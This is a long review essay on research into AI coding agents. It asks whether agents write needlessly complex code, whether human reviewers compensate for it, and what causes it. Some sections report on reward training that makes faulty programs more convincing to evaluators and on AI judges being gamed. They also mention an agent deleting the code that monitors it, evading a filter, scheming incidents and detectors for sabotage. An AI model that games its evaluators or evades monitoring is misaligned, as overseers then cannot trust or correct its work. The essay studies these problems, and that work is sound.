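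These averages understate the surplus, because a patch with a single block of code automatically counts as fully needed. Across all the code blocks in the SWE-bench Verified patches, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were surplus, so a developer's patch can't be assumed to be minimal.

However, code can pass its tests without meeting its requirements, so Goel and colleagues had a language model write small programs that ran the code with and without each surplus block. Removing the block changed the code's behaviour in 89% of cases, for example by altering how it handled an unusual input. Reviewers therefore can't skip surplus code on the assumption that it's harmless.

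The researchers then counted a block as needed if it made the code behave like the developer's version. Under this standard, the surplus in the average patch fell to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers, so agents now had more. But the standard favours developers, since any block of theirs that affects behaviour automatically counts as needed. When the researchers counted any block that affected behaviour as needed, agents again had slightly less surplus than developers, at 2.2% compared with 3%. Whether agents or developers write more surplus code therefore depends on what counts as needed.

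The method also misses unnecessary complexity within a block. If an agent added the layered delivery-fee code from earlier as one block, removing it would break the shop, so all 19 lines would count as needed even though six would be enough. A model that rewrites a whole function to fix one line can also produce a single block that counts as needed. This helps explain why Zhu and colleagues found so much over-editing and Goel and colleagues found less, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

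### Programs that agents extend themselves

In both of those studies, the models started with human-written code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them as new requirements arrived, over 196 stages in total. It measured verbosity and erosion at each stage. Verbosity is the share of lines that match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other lines. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function contributes its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length to the program's total.

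Agents' code averaged 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 for 473 human-written Python projects. Both measures usually got worse as agents added features. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent first used a standard Python tool to read command-line options, then replaced it with a loop that handled seven options using nearly identical pairs of branches. This is a convincing case of unnecessary complexity because the agent's first version used a simpler approach.

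The averages are less convincing. The human projects did different jobs and included large frameworks, while the agents wrote small tools and services. Orlanski and colleagues also based their list of wasteful patterns on agents' code, so it may leave out bad habits that are more common among people. They report that verbosity grew about seven times as fast in agents' programs as in human ones, but they compared agents' stages, each of which added a feature, with individual human commits, which can be tiny.

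Newer agents do better on verbosity. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard gave these figures in November 2026, all at the same very high effort setting:

| Agent | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.38 | 0.66 |

GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the average for the human projects, but its erosion is well above theirs. Effort also affects the scores. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 scored 0.35 for verbosity and 0.70 for erosion.

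Small differences on this leaderboard mean little. It does not label the instructions each agent received, and two of its GPT-5.4 entries match runs in which Orlanski and colleagues had told the agent to avoid bloat or to plan first. The newer agents may therefore not all have received the same instructions. The leaderboard also reports that wasteful patterns account for 76 to 93% of lines, but that verbosity, which is described as including all those lines, is only 16 to 51%. These figures cannot both be right, so at least one column must not measure what its description says.

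### What the premise can claim

Working code written by AI agents often contains parts that someone could remove or replace with something smaller. The experiments by Zhu and Goel support this directly because they compare AI-written code with a simpler version that passes the same tests. The other studies mostly compare AI-written code with averages for human code, or with human code that may do a different job. Their results can suggest where to look for needless code, but they can't show how much of it there is.

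The evidence does not establish that AI-written code is more needlessly complex than human code. The argument for limiting complexity does not depend on this comparison, because removing surplus code helps reviewers whoever wrote it. The comparison does matter to the claim that AI makes each change harder to review, and on current evidence, whether that claim holds depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 left about one surplus block of code per three bug fixes, while Gemini 3.7 Flash left more than one per fix.

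The amount of surplus code also limits how much reviewers could gain from removing it. If a team cut a quarter of the code from a 233-line change, the size of the shorter of the two large changes in Baum's experiment, the reviewer would still have about 175 lines to read. That is far more than the 31 lines in the small change, on which reviewers did much better. Tests make up an even larger share of the reading, at 60% of all the lines agents changed in the SWE-bench Verified patches. Many projects want those tests, and a team that cuts them to shorten a review may lose a check that would have caught a bug.

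## Whether reviewers compensate when the author is an AI

Complexity would matter less if reviewers compensated for it, but the third premise of the argument is that they do not. Reviewers who spend longer on a complex change might find as many of its flaws as they would in a simple one. Knowing that an AI wrote the code could lead them to check it more closely, if they distrust the author, or less closely. Most research on the question measures how long people look at code or how they feel about it, and very little counts the flaws they find.

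### Automation bias and distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and so to check its work less. A person makes an error of commission by accepting something the system got wrong, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem the system didn't handle. Spinellis (2026) applies the idea to code review in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. A reviewer who accepts an agent's duplicate of an existing routine makes an error of commission. One who doesn't notice that the agent left out an error handler makes an error of omission, which is easy to do because the missing lines don't appear in the diff.

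Spinellis also argues that programmers usually find out when they have misunderstood a program, because they fail to change it correctly, whereas a reviewer can approve a change that passed its tests and never learn of the misunderstanding. This is plausible, but it comes from an opinion post that draws its psychology from other fields and has no data on reviewers.

Yang and colleagues summarise a more relevant controlled study, although the AI in it was a second reviewer rather than the author. Expert developers who received a review written by a language model shifted their attention and found more minor problems, but they found no additional serious ones and saved no time. This falls short of automation bias, since Yang and colleagues do not suggest that the developers missed serious problems they would otherwise have found.

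Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they start with less trust in pull requests written by AI. Yet they described much the same range of checks for AI-written and human-written changes.

Distrust can also change a decision without leading to closer reading. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. They then told the participants that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Some switched to the "human" fix, although AI had written both. The experiment measured which fix participants preferred but didn't check whether they had spotted anything wrong with the other one.

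### Human-written code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) put an AI label on code that people had written, to separate reactions to AI authorship from the quality of AI-written code. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. The code came from two popular open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, when few programmers had AI assistants. The researchers shortened it and added faults.

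Seven code segments, from 2 to 25 lines long, could carry a label. The label named a fictional AI tool, showed a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and highlighted the segment on the screen.

The experiment had a crossover design in which each participant reviewed two files with labels and two without. The researchers rotated the labels so that each segment appeared with a label for half of the participants and without one for the other half.

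An eye tracker recorded how long each person's gaze rested on a segment and how far it jumped between rests. The researchers used jump length to measure thoroughness because shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming.

People looked at labelled code for longer, mainly when the code already took a while to read. The time rose from about 15 seconds to 20 for six lines with nested conditions, and from about 25 seconds to 40 for the 25-line segment. It hardly changed for very short, simple segments. The length of people's eye jumps differed by only two or three pixels on most segments.

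Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but were no more thorough. Jump length is a narrow measure of thoroughness, though. A reviewer who reads a segment line by line twice will look at it for longer without making shorter jumps, and the second reading may catch a mistake. The extra time may also have come from the prompt rather than from distrust. Only the labelled code came with a prompt, and fourteen participants used it in their reviews, some by looking back and forth between it and the code.

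The researchers also suggest that the label matters more for complex code because reviewers suspect that an AI's complexity is unnecessary. Seven segments are too few to establish this, but a comment from one participant, a game developer, supports it. This developer assumes "there's probably a reason behind it" when a person writes strangely complex code, but finds the same code odd when an AI writes it. If many reviewers think this way, they may question needless complexity more readily in an agent's code than in a colleague's.

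It is unknown whether the extra time led reviewers to find more flaws. Every file contained flaws, but the researchers did not count how many each person found, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

Baum's experiment allows a rough guess at how much a label could help. Participants spent about 25 minutes on each large change and found about one more flaw for every additional 15 minutes. If a label made them spend 60% longer, and the extra time was as productive as that association suggests, they would have found about 46% of the flaws instead of 35%, still well short of the 59% they found in the small change. The guess is generous, because 60% was the largest increase on any segment and the association may not be causal.

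### An experiment that counted repaired bugs

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted flaws. They gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs with faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told only half the participants where the code had come from. Of the other 14, 11 never realised that an AI had written it.

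The programs contained 12 bugs. Participants who knew that the code was AI-written made 97 of 168 possible successful repairs (57.7%), and the others made 75 of 168 (44.6%). The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also searched more and had a higher mental workload.

Everyone had the same limit of 20 minutes per program, so the result is better evidence of how people used their time than of what they would achieve with more. Participants who looked at the code more, relative to the comments, fixed slightly more bugs, but the correlation was only 0.10 and could easily be due to chance.

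This is the best evidence against the third premise, because awareness of AI authorship was associated with better results as well as more effort. It is still weak evidence, because the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and the participants, unlike pull request reviewers, knew that their job was to repair code. Some of the mistakes were also ones that today's models would be unlikely to make, such as giving a lion feathers.

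The effect may also fade as AI-written code becomes normal. In Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues' (2026) *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with a note saying whether the author had used AI. The note made no detectable difference to their ratings of the code or its author, or to the number of comments they left. Nearly 98% of the engineers used AI to write code themselves.

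Three of the four pieces contained seeded defects, but the researchers compared ratings and comments rather than detection rates. Some participants may also have overlooked the note. Of the reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the note said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author had not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing such labels if nearly every change carries one.

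### Approval rates as reviewers gain experience

Field data can help show whether reviewers become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public projects during 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

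The median time between a pull request's opening and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues attribute this mostly to longer queues rather than slower reading, so the delay doesn't show that reviewers took more care.

They think reviewers got used to agents' code and began approving it with less scrutiny. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. Approval of agents' changes also followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against the idea that the agents had just improved. But experience grows with time, so the two are hard to separate, and people may also have learned to give agents better instructions.

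Reviewers may have left fewer comments because they were careless or because the code was better. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as before. However, close inspection of better code would also produce fewer comments, so nobody can tell which explanation is right without a count of the flaws in the approved changes.

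Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that human review of agent-written pull requests has become more common. Over half of those merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. This does not contradict the results on habituation, because more changes can get a human reviewer even while each reviewer approves more readily.

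It is harder to reconcile with the 44.3% that Amplifying found in a smaller sample a few months later. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such comparisons can depend on definitions. In their data, agent-written changes appear to get either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer.

### Felt effort and measured effort

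Reviewers who use AI to help them read may also misjudge how hard they are working. White, Rose and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 computer science students in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. Each student read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, which the researchers had developed for the study. The students could ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, about three of the programs, and after each program they took a four-question quiz without Gemini. The AI was a reading aid and had not written the code.

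To measure effort, the researchers attached a small motor to each student's shoulder or arm. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention.

| Measure | With AI help, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower |
| Reaction time while reading the code | 12.7% slower |
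| Reaction time during the quiz, after the AI was gone | 6.9% slower |
| Effort and difficulty the students reported | No significant difference |
| Average quiz score out of 4 | 3.22 compared with 3.23 |

The students apparently worked harder with AI help without feeling that they did. However, a modest rise in felt effort could have gone undetected, because each student filled in the questionnaires only six times, whereas the reaction-time result is based on 8,048 button presses.

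Extra effort isn't necessarily bad either. Many students said they checked Gemini's explanations against the code, which takes work but could be worthwhile. About a quarter said they relied on the explanations instead of the code, and one of them "missed a lot of vital information" as a result.

The quiz could not show whether the added effort helped, since students got full marks on about half of the programs. The study also limited their reading time and did not ask them to find flaws, so it provides no evidence on whether more time or effort helps people find more flaws. The study is relevant to review because most of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed had used AI to help with reviews. If these developers don't notice the added effort, they may not allow enough time for it.

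### Missing intent

Careful reading can't catch every error. Suppose a delivery-fee function gives free delivery when `total >= 50`, but the shop wanted it only on orders above 50. A reviewer can't discover the mistake from the code unless someone tells them what the shop wanted.

Many practitioners say AI-written code makes this problem worse. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads about code review, used a language model to tag the claims in them, and built a theory from the results by hand. In their theory, review becomes slower, less effective and more discouraging when nobody can explain why the code is as it is. Reviewers have to work out the purpose of a change before they can judge whether the code achieves it.

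The theory also proposes that polished code makes reviewers read less closely, and that sceptical reviewers compensate by reading more closely, which helps them catch more but takes more time.

These are reasonable hypotheses, but the evidence for them is posts in which people say what they believe about review. Nobody timed the reviews or counted the flaws. Some posts come from companies with something to sell, and AI may have written parts of others. A large sample does not fix this, because thousands of people can repeat the same untested opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call the theory proposed rather than validated.

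The eye-tracking experiment partly supports this. Of the 14 participants who used the prompt, five checked the code against it, seven used it to understand the code, and two did both. Reviewers evidently want to know the intent behind a change. But participants took longer when they had the prompt, and because it always came with the AI label, the experiment cannot isolate the prompt's effect.

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if people think human reviewers are struggling.

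Another 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, which doesn't fit well with the claim that reviewers don't understand the intent. A further 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. These are self-assessments, and people who are not "very confident" may still understand the code well enough to find its flaws. Few of their employers could check whether they do, because only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach production.

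## Accident, training pressure and intent as sources of hard-to-review code

A reviewer who understands the purpose of a change may still wonder why the code is so complicated. The AI model may have learned to write that way from the code in its training data. Its training may have rewarded whatever evaluators approved, and they may have favored complicated code. Or the model, or the person using it, may have deliberately made the code complicated to hide something from reviewers.

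Different causes of hard-to-review code need different remedies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* discusses an AI agent that deletes the code monitoring it. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter. Similarly, a limit on complexity may work well against a clumsy author, but an author that adds complexity on purpose could adapt to it.

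### Habits learned from existing code

Language models learn to program by predicting what comes next in large amounts of existing code, including plenty of bad code. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the bad code matters by training two copies of a small model. The first was trained on 4.4 million Python functions, about 5% of which an automated checker had flagged for problems such as security weaknesses and dead code. The second was trained on the same set without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors.

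Two copies of a model, one trained on the full data and the other on cleaner code, each wrote their own version of 551,641 functions from short descriptions. The checker flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's. Both copies solved about half of a standard set of programming problems, so the cleaner data did not make the model noticeably less capable.

This is good evidence that models learn bad coding practices from their training data, but weaker evidence about complexity. Only 16 of the checker's 686 rules concerned maintainability, and the same checker both cleaned the data and graded the results. Some faults were common in the model's code but rare in its training data, such as a condition whose two branches contain the same instructions. This is needless complexity that the model can't simply have copied from people, so some complexity is probably the model's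 own mistake.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, measured complexity more directly. They had a language model tidy up a large collection of Python functions, then trained three coding models on either the original or the tidied version. Each model wrote 1,000 functions, and an automated tool counted the cases of high cognitive complexity:

| Model | Before this training | After training on original code | After training on tidied code |
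|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12 | 35 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11 | 10 | 6 |

The difference is large for only one of the models, and the counts for the other two are so small that chance could explain their differences. Tidying had a clearer effect on badly chosen names, which fell by more than half in all three models. These models are also small and old, and no one can repeat the experiment on today's leading models except the companies that make them.

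*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports that design flaws in AI-written code correlate strongly with those in human-written code, and suggests that the AI's flaws come from its training data. This explanation is plausible, but some tasks may lead any author, human or AI, to the same flaws. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviews 114 papers on training data and code quality and concludes that the field still needs controlled studies that trace flaws to their causes.

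### Rewards that favour length or ignore it

After learning from existing text and code, most models go through further training that rewards some outputs over others. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works as follows:

1. People rate the model's answers or choose the better of two.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgements.
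3. The original model produces many new answers, and training adjusts it towards the kinds that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model learns people's mistakes along with their good judgement. If people tend to approve long answers, for example, training will favour length even when the extra text is useless.

People seem to slightly prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. An AI annotator following a rule that favoured longer answers matched 57.1% of the users' choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. Training can amplify this weak preference over many rounds.

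It is less clear that a preference for long answers leads to bloated code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites work in which gains in reward from RLHF came largely from longer answers. It also describes a bias in GRPO, another widely used training method, that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. But the studies of these effects did not measure code quality.

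Companies also use AI models as judges, whose preferences can differ from those of developers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI judges with developers who had chosen between two answers. In chats about programming, the judges preferred longer explanations of code and the developers preferred shorter ones. In one editing task that the paper describes, the developer chose the version with fewer safeguards and the judge chose the one with more. One example can't show that this is typical, but if it is, training with AI judges could help explain the unrequested checks that Zhu and colleagues found in models' repairs.

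Coding agents often learn from a reward based on whether their code passes tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that such rewards usually check only the final state of the project. A one-line fix and a 60-line fix therefore earn the same reward if both pass.

This kind of training doesn't necessarily create bloat, but it doesn't discourage it either. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) argues this about agents' needless precautions, such as rerunning a test on unchanged code. Runs succeed as often with these precautions as without them, so a reward for success can't discourage them. The paper studies what agents do while working rather than the code they submit, but the argument also applies to code that could be removed without failing a test.

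### The programming experiment of 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reports the best-known test of whether reward training makes faulty code harder to judge. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small even for 2024, to imitate correct solutions to programming puzzles.

The researchers did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they simulated human judgement. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the puzzle. This reward correlated at 0.59 with human evaluators' later verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. It was a reasonable stand-in for hurried evaluators, but the programming part of the training used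 no human feedback.

Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle, and each puzzle had 34 tests on average.

| Result | Before reward training | After reward training |
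|---|---|---|
| False approvals, as a share of faulty programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts of any kind | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program in seconds | 540 | 558 |

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the later programs. With so few students, the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

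The students made more mistakes on the later programs even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort does not explain the increase. This supports the premise that reviewers do not make up for the lost accuracy when code is harder to judge, although the time limit gave the students little opportunity to do so.

The faulty programs also became more complex, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. Wen and colleagues argue that this made the programs harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. In one example, a faulty program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

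The experiment cannot show how much of the rise in the students' false approvals came from added complexity, because the programs had also changed in other ways. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for, and they passed simple tests more often. A model that learns to pass simple tests will mislead people who rely on them, even if its code is readable.

A further run by Wen and colleagues provides better evidence about the reward. They rewarded the model only when its program passed every test. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the two-test reward. Since the main change was the reward, this suggests that the weaker two-test reward caused most of the earlier rise in false approvals. For this run, they report people's verdicts but not how complex the code became.

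### Objections to the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the experiment's code and found problems that the original paper had not mentioned. During training, the software cut off each programming problem after 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Roughly a third of the problems were longer than this, so the model had to solve them without seeing the full instructions.

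The same 384-token limit applied to the model's answers, and this affects the finding about complexity most. A longer program would be incomplete and would probably fail its tests. Chandna and colleagues point out that this may have encouraged the model to write denser code. Helper functions take up space, so the limit could explain why the model used fewer of them even if harder-to-read code had no advantage with evaluators.

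The limits are a less convincing explanation for the false approvals. Chandna and colleagues believe the limits inflated the paper's results, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect in programming. The run that rewarded passing every test misled people much less, so if it used the same limits, they cannot be the main cause.

The critique is more damaging to the other half of the paper, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The software had shortened the stories so much that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model's input did not include the story, so training could make the model more persuasive but had little chance of making its answers more accurate.

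Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result for one of the two versions of this task. They then switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full story, and made smaller corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result must have depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

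The critique offers a rival explanation for the complex code but does not test it, because it repeats neither the programming training nor the study with human evaluators.

Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest AI firms may have to accept this. They had deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input, because human raters rarely have time to check a long source. They said intention is a matter of degree and stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

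The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since real raters often lack information, but weaker about the shortened stories, because a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would normally fix the problem. The programming experiment still shows that a narrow reward can make faulty programs more convincing, but not that ordinary RLHF does so, or that evaluators' approval made the code more complex.

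### Later experiments with AI judges

Nobody seems to have repeated the programming experiment with people. Two experiments from 2026 tested the same idea with AI judges and mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to win the approval of a weaker model acting as judge. The reward kept rising, but after a while the trained model's accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then added a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. This kept the judge reliable for longer, and the trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

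In early trials, the critic began writing much longer comments and won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments, so the researchers had to impose a word limit. This is direct evidence that training against a judge can produce excess length, though in arguments rather than code.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a change in the opposite direction. A small model answered school mathematics problems and learned from its own judgements of its answers. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it approved after training were cleanly laid out and, on average, shorter than those it had approved before.

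Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 to 13 percentage points. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the gap did not grow, so rewarding approval was again the likely cause.

These experiments support the claim that training for approval can make output more likely to be approved without making it more correct, but not that it always leads to complexity. Training favours whatever a judge fails to check properly, which might be a long argument or a neat answer. If human reviewers are more likely to approve faulty code when they can't follow it, training on their approvals would favour complex code. If polish makes them careless, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, training would instead favour code that looks simple.

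### Evidence of a deliberate aim

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a practical definition of intent by Ward and colleagues, in which an agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason for its choice. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been certain anyway. For example, if a model writes the same tangled code when approval is guaranteed, it did not tangle the code to get approval.

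The definition also helps separate a fixed habit from a choice. If past evaluators approved tangled code and training made the model write it everywhere, their approval would explain the habit, but the model would not be choosing tangled code to get a particular change past a particular reviewer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws a related distinction between being able to mislead people and choosing an output because it misleads them.

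A checklist in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) asks researchers who propose a mechanism to give at least one prediction that could prove false and one competing explanation. The causes of complex code do lead to different predictions:

| Cause | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Habit from data | Cleaner training code leads to plainer output | Train copies of a model on different code |
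| Reward for approval | Complexity rises during reward training, and rises less when the reward depends on correctness | Compare the code before and after training under each reward |
| Aim to get past review | Complexity depends on whether the model expects a review, especially when it knows the code is faulty | Change only what the model believes about the review |

None of these checks is decisive alone. A model might write differently for reviewers because its training data linked reviews with a certain style, or because it detected that it was being tested. There can also be more than one cause, and training for approval could in principle produce a model that actively seeks it.

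According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the most convincing sign of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the agent claims to believe. A coding agent leaves a record of its actions, so investigators can compare what it found with what it told the reviewer. If the log showed a failed test but the agent reported that every test passed, that would be much more worrying than a function with too many branches, though the agent could still have misread the log.

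Looking inside the model may not settle the question either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal signals. It had been almost perfect at spotting code from a model trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. This fits their view that the misleading programs were not deliberate, but the detector might also have failed for another reason.

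*Model Incrimination* argues that worrying behaviour alone cannot show that a model has bad intentions, because confusion can produce the same behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) similarly treats real incidents as ordinary mistakes when the evidence is unclear, but warns that this explanation will become less plausible for some behaviour as models improve. It is still a plausible explanation for needless complexity, since current models leave surplus code in many of their successful patches.

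A short calculation shows why complex code is such weak evidence of intent. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing complex code = odds before × P(complex | deliberate) / P(complex | not deliberate)

Needlessly complex code is unlikely to be a deliberate attempt to get a flaw past review if such attempts are rare and innocent complexity is common. To use invented figures, if one change in 10,000 is a deliberate attempt, and 60% of those changes are needlessly complex compared with 30% of all others, then seeing needless complexity doubles the odds to only about two in 10,000. Innocent complexity is common among people. In Goel's study, about a third of the code blocks in the developers' own patches were surplus. A reviewer who finds needless complexity therefore has good reason to ask for a plainer version, but not to accuse anyone.

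### Flaws in short code

Simple code can still be malicious or incorrect. In underhanded-code contests, programmers write code that looks innocent but misbehaves, and the successful entries suggest that careful reading alone cannot rule out a hidden flaw. AI control experiments test safeguards on the assumption that a model may be working against its overseers. They often combine limited human checking with automated monitoring because people can't read everything closely.

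Code with ordinary mistakes can also be short. The AI-written functions in Cotroneo's study were shorter than the human ones but triggered security warnings more often. The delivery-fee function with `>=` in place of `>` had the same length and complexity as the correct one.

AI judges also have trouble with such code. In Zhou's test on programming problems, a very small model approved about 45% of its own faulty programs, including some that were cleanly structured. People miss flaws even in short code; about a quarter of the developers in Baum's experiment overlooked the swapped values in the small change.

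## Complexity budgets: limits on what may be sent for review

A complexity budget limits how large or complex a change may be when it goes to review. The team sets the limit in advance and can apply it without knowing why the code is complicated. If an AI agent submits 900 lines where the team allows 300, the agent or the person running it has to deal with the excess before review starts.

### What a team can limit

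Every kind of budget leaves something unrestricted. The limits in this table are only illustrations:

| What the team limits | Possible limit | What stays unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 300 per pull request | Short but intricate code |
| Files touched | 10 per pull request | Long changes to one file |
| Complexity of each function | Cyclomatic complexity of 10 | The number of functions |
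| Total complexity added | 20 across all changed files | Long code with few decisions |
| New dependencies | None without approval | Code the author writes in place of a library |

A dependency is outside code that a program relies on, such as a library for handling dates. Adding one may take a single line in the diff, but the team then relies on code that its reviewers may never have read. In *Writing LLM-created code*, the Rust Project, which develops the Rust programming language, asks contributors to think before adding dependencies. But if a strict limit keeps an agent from using a library, the agent may write its own version, which the reviewer then has to read.

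When a change exceeds its budget, the team can reject it, ask the author to shrink or split it, or add a reviewer. Google says in *Small CLs* (a CL is a proposed change) that reviewers may reject a change solely because it is too large, but that they usually ask for a series of smaller ones. The Rust Project says a reviewer can give every member of the relevant team a chance to review a substantial change to Rust.

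A second reviewer would catch some of the flaws that the first misses in a large change. But going by the earlier estimate from Baum's experiment, two people reading the large change would still miss more flaws like the swapped values than one person reading the small change.

Few open-source projects have responded to AI-written code by limiting the size of changes. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 policies on AI contributions, most of them from popular projects. They found ten kinds of countermeasure against low-quality AI submissions, and none was a cap on lines per pull request. The most common was to close poor pull requests with little or no review, which made up 91 of the 188 countermeasure instances.

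Three policies limited the number of pull requests instead. Kilo Code, for example, tells contributors to have no more than three open at a time. WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, has a similar cap but can make exceptions for contributors whose work is consistently good. These caps reduce overload, but they don't limit the size of each pull request.

The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* sets a budget for the whole project. If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window are AI-created, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. This is meant to prevent AI from overwhelming the codebase or becoming a practical requirement for contributors.

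This does little to limit reviewers' work. If people wrote 600 of the merged pull requests, AI could have written another 600 of any length, and reviewers have already read a change by the time it merges. The same policy also requires contributors to find a willing reviewer before opening an AI-created pull request for review, which probably protects reviewers better.

### Where the published numbers come from

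McCabe proposed the limit of 10 on a function's cyclomatic complexity. In their guidance for the US standards institute NIST, Watson and McCabe defend it by arguing that more complex functions tend to contain more errors, and that errors become much more likely above a certain threshold. They accept that the exact number is controversial, and that some organisations have used limits as high as 15 successfully, but they would reserve higher limits for projects with several advantages, such as experienced staff and a comprehensive test plan. NASA uses a threshold of 15 for safety-critical components and requires a review, approval and a documented reason for any component that exceeds it.

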